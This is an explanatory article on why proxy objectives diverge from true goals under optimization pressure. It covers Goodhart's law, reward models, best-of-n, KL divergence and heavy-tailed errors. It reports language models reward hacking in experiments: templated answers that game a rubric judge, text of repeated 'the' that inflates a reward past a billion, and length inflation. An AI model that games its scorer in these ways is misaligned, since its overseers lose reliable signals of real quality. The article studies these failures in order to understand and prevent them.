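# Why proxy objectives agree with intent on typical inputs but diverge at their optima

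## Proxies, true objectives and optimization pressure

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the true objective, which is what they care about but cannot measure directly. For example, education officials who want children to read well count correct answers on a test, and developers who want a chatbot to give sound advice train it on scores from a second AI model. A proxy is useful because it tracks the true objective on typical inputs, meaning those that turn up often when nobody is trying to raise the score. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search or training process favours high proxy scores. A proxy can agree with the true objective on almost all the outcomes that arise under little pressure and still give its highest scores to bad outcomes, which a strong enough search will find.

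### Goodhart's law

The adage about this problem comes from monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, traced it to his years as an adviser at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he estimated the British demand for money, the relation that links how much money people hold to incomes and interest rates, and found it quite stable. The Bank cited this as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could keep money under control. The limits were removed in 1971, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held for narrow money. He attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the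 relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone using it for control. Most people now know a later version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law, a similar remark about social indicators, arguably came first.

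School testing in Texas in the 1990s is a well-documented everyday case. Students had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. A federal survey test given in the same period, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), had no consequences for those who took it. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on the two tests. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, roughly in line with the rest of the country.

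The same researchers also gave three other tests, in maths and science, to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual students' scores on the state test correlated moderately with their scores on the others (0.42 to 0.53). When school averages were compared, those correlations fell to between −0.07 and 0.21, although the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One possible explanation is that the pressure acted on schools, which decide how much class time to spend practising for the test, so school averages came to reflect practice as well as skill. Klein and colleagues thought test practice was a plausible cause of the statewide gap but did not establish it, and they warned that their 20 schools might be unusual. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, also found larger gains on high-stakes tests than on low-stakes ones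 in several states with quite different testing systems. The proxy exaggerated the progress, but reading scores on the national test still improved a little, and nothing in these figures suggests that children came to read worse.

### Scoring and training in AI

In AI, a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions or outputs. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The reference policy is the one developers start from. Having people grade every answer would be too expensive, so developers use a cheaper scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common kinds. A reward model is trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. An AI judge is a language model that grades in place of people. Automatic checks, such as test suites, are used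 for code and mathematics. All three are imperfect: a reward model reduces many people's differing values to one number, an AI judge's blind spots affect its grades, and a test suite checks the result but not how the system reached it.

In reinforcement learning against such a score, the policy produces answers, the scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, unlike in ordinary training on fixed examples, the policy learns from its own current output, so the answers that reach the scorer keep changing during training.

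To find out whether rising scores mean better answers, experimenters need a measure that isn't being optimized. They call it the gold reward and treat it as the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Because this gold reward is itself a model of human preferences, it misses any difference between the preferences people record and what they actually want.

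*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a small AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 separate medical questions and graded the answers with both the training judge (the proxy) and a stronger judge (the gold standard) that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%.

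The stronger judge makes mistakes too, so the size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little, and the shape of the curves is better evidence. A judge that is always ten points too harsh lowers its whole curve by ten points, but that constant error cannot make its curve fall while the other judge's rises. Errors that changed along with the answers could, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers had lost their variety and settled into templates. Rubrics encourage this because generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, and a tidy bulleted opening can satisfy them whatever the medical content.

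### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to apply optimization pressure without changing the policy itself. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At n = 1 there is no optimization, and the pressure increases with n.

Researchers usually express the result as a distance from the reference policy, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new policy q and a reference policy p it is

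KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log [q(y) / p(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as q concentrates on outputs that p rarely produces. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of 1.40 nats means that the new policy's outputs are, on geometric average, about four times as likely under the new policy as under the reference.

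For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for 100, 5.91 for 1,000 and 8.21 for 10,000. The derivation is short. Rank all outputs by proxy score and give each its percentile u, from 0 to 1, so that the reference policy spreads evenly over u. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), because one draw must land at u and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, and substituting it yields the formula.

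The step to percentiles assumes that no single output has much of the probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws one takes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is roughly true of long answers from a language model.

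Developers also often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during reinforcement learning, to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference. KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization pressure only within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize the proxy.

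### A proxy that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose a proxy scores 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs correctly but gives its top scores to the other 0.1%, which are bad. Anyone who tests it on a sample of ordinary outputs will think it is excellent.

Best-of-n picks a bad output whenever at least one of the n draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. To see how this affects the true objective, suppose the good outputs have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proxy ranks them perfectly, and a bad output is worth 0.

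| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a bad output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 |

The proxy is the same in every row, and its accuracy on the reference policy's outputs is 99.9% throughout. That figure is an average, so it mostly reflects typical outputs. The result of a search depends on the few outputs with the highest scores, and here all of those are bad. Up to n = 31, or about 2.5 nats, the search does more good than harm because it mostly sorts better answers from worse ones. Beyond that point, each further draw adds little quality and another chance of selecting one of the bad outputs.

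Testing does not easily solve this problem. A random sample of n outputs is exactly as likely to contain a bad one as a best-of-n search is to return one. If about one output in 1,000 is bad, a developer who inspects 100 will find nothing wrong about nine times in ten, and may then run a search over 10,000, which will almost certainly return a bad one.

A less lopsided proxy can also fail under optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two have probability 0.49 each and true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks them correctly, scoring them 0.62 and 0.48. The third has probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its proxy score to 0.64, just above the best output's. Over the reference policy's outputs, the correlation between proxy and truth is 0.88. Under best-of-n sampling,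 average acceptability peaks at 0.84 with four draws and falls to 0.47 by a hundred draws, well below the 0.74 obtained without optimization.

Best-of-n can only return outputs sampled from the reference policy, so its risk depends on how rare bad outputs are and how many samples it draws. Reinforcement learning can make a rare output common. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If bad outputs made up 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs and scored 6.9β higher than the good ones, which all had the same score, half of the optimal policy's outputs would be bad.

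### What can happen to the true objective

As optimization pressure grows, the proxy score rises because the search selects for it. The true objective can keep rising too, level off, or peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example of the first case, a proxy equal to the true objective plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so more search is always better. For the second case, if the worked example had no bad outputs for the proxy to misjudge, but the proxy could not tell the best tenth of the good ones apart, the average true value would climb to 0.95 and stay there. The third case occurs in the table and in the medical experiment, where the gold score peaked and then fell. Optimizing past this peak, or turning point, is called overoptimization.

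Knowing where to stop matters a great deal when the true objective falls. It matters less when the true objective levels off, because extra optimization then wastes effort and produces misleadingly high proxy scores but does little other harm. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, in a pattern regular enough to fit curves to. The true objective can also decline from the first step, or dip and recover.

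There are three main explanations of why a proxy and a true objective diverge, and more than one can apply to the same case. The first is that selection favours the proxy's errors. A very high score is partly a sign of quality and partly a sign that the scorer erred upwards, and if huge errors are common enough, they account for nearly all of the highest scores. The second is that the search leaves the inputs on which anyone checked the proxy, and the relation between proxy and objective does not hold on the new inputs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant extremal. The third is that the proxy omits something that competes for the same resources as the things it counts, so raising the score takes resources away from what it omits. The contrary view is that designers can avoid divergence, because it depends on where a particular proxy's errors lie and on how the search proceeds, and they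 have some control over both.

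## First explanation: selection favours the proxy's errors

In the first explanation, an output's proxy score is its true value plus an error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for positive error. This holds even if the errors average zero and are unrelated to quality. The explanation requires only that the proxy be noisy, so it applies to almost any measurement. The damage depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

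### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked this out for business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The average gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows to 1.54 with ten options and about 3.2 with a thousand.

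*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of its option. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option with the highest true value B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for B. This difference averages zero for B, because B's identity depends only on the true values and its estimate is unbiased. It therefore averages zero or more for A.

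The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which they traced to a mistake in their simulation.) Errors that all the options share do less harm. A company comparing several ways to develop one oil field may overestimate how much oil is there, but that raises every estimate and doesn't favour any option.

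Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. This removes the disappointment on average if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim questions where those distributions would come from.

The curse means that the chosen option tends to be worse than expected, though it may still be the best one available. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) makes a similar point about predictors in general. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the very best. Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. For every 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The group of 500 is much more likely to include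 someone exceptionally conscientious, so the richest person probably comes from that group. Even so, if you can observe only intelligence, the most intelligent person is still your best guess for the richest.

### Normally distributed errors

When true values and errors are both normal, the exact size of the effect is easy to derive. Let X be the true value and Z the error, independent and each with mean zero, and let the proxy score be u = X + Z. Among outputs with score u, the probability density of a true value x is proportional to

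exp(−x² / 2Var(X)) × exp(−(u − x)² / 2Var(Z)).

The first factor is how common that true value is, and the second is how common the error is that would bring it up to u. Their product is another normal curve, and completing the square shows that its centre is at

E[X | score = u] = u × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With variances of 1 for the true value and 0.25 for the error, the fraction is 0.8. An output with a score of 5 therefore has an expected true value of 4 and an expected error of 1. The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Under best-of-n sampling, this proxy gives the following averages.

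| n | Winning score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

The true value keeps rising all the way down the table even as the gap between it and the score widens, so a widening gap is not evidence of overoptimization. A much noisier proxy gives the same pattern with smaller gains. If the error variance were 9, the fraction would be 0.1, and a score of 10 would imply a true value of 1. Normal errors with a fixed variance, independent of the true value, cannot make the true value start to fall as the score rises.

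Normally distributed errors can make expected quality fall as the measured result rises, if the size of the errors varies from case to case. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) imagines a government running trials of 2,000 health treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, and nobody knows which trials are which. Expected quality rises to about 0.64 for a trial result of 2.5, falls to about 0.52 for a result of 4.5, and rises again to 1 for a result of 10. In the middle range, a better result mainly makes it more likely that the trial was one of the noisy ones. Neyman then lets the errors' standard deviation follow a log-normal distribution across trials, so there is no upper limit on how noisy a trial can be. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8,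 and only falls after that. Each trial's error is still normal, but the errors of all the trials together have a heavy tail.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Formally, an error Z is heavy-tailed if P(Z > t) × e^(at) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. A standard normal error is over a million times less likely to exceed 6 than to exceed 3. If the tail probability falls as 1/t³, the error is only eight times less likely to exceed 6 than to exceed 3, and the same ratio holds for 600 and 300.

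The composition of a very high score depends on how heavy the tails of quality and error are. Suppose the two are independent and add up to a score of 8. If both are standard normal, a split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as 8 and 0. If both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, 8 and 0 is about three times as likely as 4 and 4. So with normal distributions, an extreme score usually combines some quality with some error. With heavy tails, it is usually nearly all one or nearly all the other, and if the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly all error.

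*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, and scaling down the probability of all other outputs. Because a fraction c/t of outputs now scores above t, the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the probability of a score above t under the reference policy. If the tail is exponential, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays about the same however high the threshold. If the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t,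 so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces a certain worthless output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the proxy wrongly scores it at one million, while ordinary outputs score in single digits. Raising that output's probability to 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the expected proxy score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁸), or 0.0115 nats, minus about 0.001 from scaling down the other outputs' probabilities, for a total of roughly 0.01 nats. The policy still behaves as before 99.9% of the time, and its average true value hardly changes, but its average proxy score is hundreds of times higher.

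For light-tailed quantities, by contrast, the same paper shows that a policy with a small KL divergence can change the average only slightly. So if true values are light-tailed and errors make the scores heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous scores but no more true value than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not require the errors to be independent of the true values, and it also holds for language models, whose score depends only on the finished text.

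This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Best-of-n would need about 100 million draws to have a good chance of finding the million-point output. With a KL penalty whose weight β is below about 54,000, however, the optimal policy would go beyond a probability of 0.001 and produce that worthless output more than half the time. If developers instead fix the KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think the true value is likely to end up near its starting level, because giving up quality leaves more of the KL divergence for larger errors.

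They demonstrated the effect in a small language model, Pythia 1B, using an error they designed. A reward model supplied the true objective, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, it was mostly "the", and the proxy reward had passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

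The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If true values are also light-tailed and have no upper limit, the true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks. The optimal policy's multiplier for each output, e^(score/β), equals e^(X/β) × e^(Z/β), where X is the true value and Z is the error. Because X and Z are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of X. The policy therefore achieves exactly the true value that an error-free proxy would give at the same β, and the errors only increase its KL divergence. This argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of e^(Z/β) is infinite.

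Another pair of theorems covers plain selection, in which one keeps only outputs that score at least t and then raises t. Both assume independence. In the heavy-tailed case, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs under these conditions:

- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: if two such errors have an enormous sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
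- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t.

The proof depends on how flat a heavy tail is. An output with true value x passes if its error exceeds t − x. For any ordinary x, this is almost exactly as likely as an error above t, so knowing that an output passed gives almost no information about x. An output can also pass with a large true value, or with a fairly large true value and a fairly large error, but these cases are too rare to matter.

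In the light-tailed case, P(Z > t + 1) / P(Z > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. The average true value of the selected outputs then rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided true values have a finite mean and no upper bound. An output that is one unit better can pass with an error one unit smaller, which makes it far more likely to pass when the threshold is high.

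Selecting on a proxy whose errors are independent of the true value can be useless, but on average it can't be worse than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) points out that, for any given error, requiring a minimum score means requiring a minimum true value, which cannot lower the average true value.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used the same model to study whether the proxy and the goal stay correlated among the top-scoring outputs. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, that correlation drops to about zero and further optimization is useless, while in the strong form it becomes negative and further optimization does harm. Their main cases with independent errors show that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distributions.

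| True value | Error | Average true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | Rises, falls and rises again (in numerical work only) |
| Power law, heavier than the error | Power law | Keeps rising, and the correlation approaches 1 |
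| Power law, much lighter than the error | Power law | Rises, then falls |

In the exponential case, errors above a given level exceed it by the same average amount at every level. Once the threshold is above 1, good and bad outputs that pass therefore exceed it by the same amount on average, and the score no longer distinguishes them. With a power law, the average excess grows with the level. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, errors above x average 1.5x. An output worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and such errors average 15. An output worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and these average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. Among the outputs that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

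### Errors that depend on the true value

However, real errors are rarely independent of quality. For example, a reward model biased towards length makes its errors on long answers, which may be systematically worse. The errors of the 99.9% proxy in the worked example also depended on quality, since they all fell on worthless outputs. Its scores could all have lain between 0 and 1, so the fall in quality did not require heavy-tailed errors.

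Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. If the true value and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected true value at a high score u is approximately

u × (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

With the earlier variances of 1 and 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 when c is zero, 0.73 when c is 0.2 and 0.94 when c is −0.2. The expected true value therefore keeps rising with the score, although the correlation between true value and score among the top outputs goes to zero as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. They assume that true values vary more than errors do, but even without that assumption a jointly normal proxy has no turning point, because the expected true value is a linear function of the score. A proxy that is useful on typical outputs is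 therefore also useful on extreme ones.

The result is much worse in their heavy-tailed example. True values follow an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and outputs with lower true values tend to have larger errors. As the required score rises, the average true value falls towards 0, the worst possible value. (This is what they mean by the strong form, which they define more strictly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang do.) A lighter tail makes the average true value fall faster in this example, because an error of a given size then comes with an even worse output. Heavier tails usually do more harm, so the example shows that we need to know which outputs have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

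El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an even more extreme case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, yet selection drives the average true value towards minus infinity. The errors have a slightly heavier tail when the output is worse. A developer who checked the proxy's average error and its spread at every level of quality would not detect the problem.

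Selecting for high proxy scores can also fail with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other outputs without error. If every output had errors of that size, expected true value would rise without limit as the score rose. Scoring the best outputs without error prevents this, because a mediocre output with a large positive error is then far more common at high scores than an excellent one. Expected true value is about 0.9 at a score of 2 and 0.3 at a score of 4. Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at zero, but it is actually 1, which is still mediocre. The limit is 1 because outputs at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

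### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat, and compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a chatbot is a more realistic reference policy than a random generator.

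Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed to find inputs that get around a chatbot's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, and was extremely improbable as chatbot output. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain only about 0.02 in average score. The million-point output, by contrast, added 1,000 to the average score with a KL divergence of a hundredth of a nat. Overall, the results are consistent with light tails.

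The test is limited because it measured the tails of the scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. A sample of 16,000 texts would almost certainly miss an output with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Two small models from several years ago are also weak evidence about the scorers developers use now. Errors in other fields are another reason for caution. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other sciences. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as normally distributed errors would imply, and the distributions were often close to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

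If reward models have light tails, independent errors cannot explain why gold reward fell in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality, because policies that reach large errors may do so through features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

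### What this predicts about the turning point

On this explanation, the turning point comes when high scores start to come more often from large errors than from large true values. Two proxies can be equally accurate on typical inputs and have very different turning points. Kwa and colleagues showed this by simulating best-of-n with independent errors that had a quarter of the variance of the true values, as in the table for normal errors. The correlation between score and true value was therefore 0.89 in every case. With normal errors, the true value kept rising up to n = 65,536. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around n = 100 or 1,000 (about 4 to 6 nats), though it peaked far later in one combination where the tails of the error and the true value were more alike.

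El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for true values with an upper limit and power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal on typical inputs, selecting a smaller fraction of outputs than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. This threshold is nearly half of all outputs for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too pessimistic when true values can also be extreme. For a correlation of 0.89, the threshold would be about half, but most of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed simulations kept improving until n was at least 100. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, with power laws for both goal and error, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

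A forecast therefore requires knowing the tails of both the errors and the true values, but a sample of typical outputs contains very little of either. How far the true value falls is easier to interpret. Errors that are independent of the true value can bring it back down to the reference policy's level but no lower, so if it falls further, the proxy's errors must be concentrated on bad outputs.

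## Second explanation: the search leaves the inputs on which the proxy was checked

People fit or test a proxy on some set of inputs, so they have evidence that it tracks the true objective only on similar inputs. A search for high scores favours unusual inputs, so it tends to move away from that set. The proxy's scores for the new inputs are extrapolations, which can be badly wrong even if the proxy had almost no error on the inputs people checked.

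Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this extremal variant of Goodhart's law can arise. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that is nearly right in the observed range but can be wrong outside it, such as a straight line fitted to a slightly curved relation. In the second, a change in regime, the relation itself is different outside that range. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower layer would be wrong higher up.

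*Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's (2019) survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They find it more worrying than the optimizer's curse because weak optimization may not reveal it. The standard remedy for the curse, combining each estimate with a prior expectation, is also less reliable here because the prior would have to account for the flaws in proposals that a search has optimized to score well under that same prior.

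### Two correlated quantities inside a circle

Garrabrant illustrates the problem with a proxy and a true value that follow a correlated normal distribution, except that no point can lie outside a circle around the average. If each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, a circle of radius 3 removes about 3% of the points and leaves a correlation of 0.77 among the rest.

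Without the circle, the true values at a proxy score of u would centre on 0.8u with a standard deviation of 0.6, but the circle excludes any above √(9 − u²). The averages are as follows.

| Proxy score | Points scoring at least this high | Average true value at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 |
| 2.8 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.85 |
| 2.95 | 1 in 8 million | 0.38 |
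| 3 | none higher | 0 |

The average true value peaks at about 1.45, at a score of 2.1. Up to that score, the circle has little effect and selecting for the proxy works well. Beyond it, the circle excludes more and more of the high true values, and the only point with a score of 3 has a true value of 0. Without the circle, the average true value at a score of 3 would be 2.4 and would keep rising with the score. Someone who drew 100 points would expect only about one to score above 2, and so would have almost no evidence that the circle existed.

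### Answer length

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for language models. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and apply this to lengths outside that data.

An invented example shows how accurate such a model can look. Suppose an answer's quality is 2x − x², where x is its length divided by 600 words, so quality rises up to 600 words and then falls. If the training answers are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, the best-fitting straight line is 0.10 + 1.33x. On those answers, its error never exceeds 0.02 and its correlation with quality is 0.998.

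| Length in words | Score from the line | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 600 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 2.77 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 4.10 | −3.00 |

Real preference data have the first half of this pattern. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preferred answers tend to be longer, and optimized models can end up writing longer answers than those in their training data. Length is also partly a real sign of quality. When researchers weakened the link between length and reward, their reward models predicted people's preferences less accurately and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

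Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified training method that discourages length achieved similar or better chat quality with an average of 1,178 tokens. The extra length therefore seems to have brought no benefit, but this comparison is not evidence that it made the answers worse.

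### Coverage

How well a proxy's accuracy carries over to an optimized policy depends on how rare that policy's outputs are under the reference policy. Suppose the proxy's squared error averages ε² over the reference policy's outputs. For a new policy q and a reference policy p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under q ≤ √(C × ε²), where C = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of q(y) / p(y).

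*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses C to measure coverage, meaning how well the reference policy's outputs represent those of the other policy, q. A large C means poor coverage. If q produces only outputs from a group that makes up 1% of the reference policy's outputs, in the same relative proportions, C is 100 and the average error can be as high as 10ε.

For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The proxy that is right 99.9% of the time comes close to the worst case the bound allows. If its error is 1 on bad outputs and 0 on the rest, ε² is 0.001. At n = 1,000, the bound on the average error is 0.71. The actual average error is 0.63, which is the chance of picking a bad output.

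Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect proxy. Regret is how far the chosen answer falls short, on average, of those from a good comparison policy. For every method, some combination of proxy and true objective makes the regret at least ¼√(C × ε²), where C now refers to the comparison policy. If C is 100 and ε is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1. A low average error is therefore not enough if the reference policy rarely produces the best answers, because the proxy's accuracy on those answers then has little effect on the average.

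Best-of-n can fall short of even this limit. One part of its regret bound shrinks roughly as C/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. Another part grows as ε√n, because more draws also reach more of the proxy's rare errors. Even with the best choice of n, the regret can scale with ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so cutting the proxy's error by a factor of 1,000 may cut the regret by only a factor of 100. The best n also depends on C and ε, which vary between prompts and which developers usually don't know. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a selection rule that penalizes C directly, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In their tests on school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but accuracy under their rule did not fall.

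Limiting the KL divergence is a weaker safeguard, because the divergence averages the logarithm of q(y)/p(y) instead of the ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the divergence is modest, as happened with the million-point output.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a similar guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the true objective is r under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

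true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))] / r.

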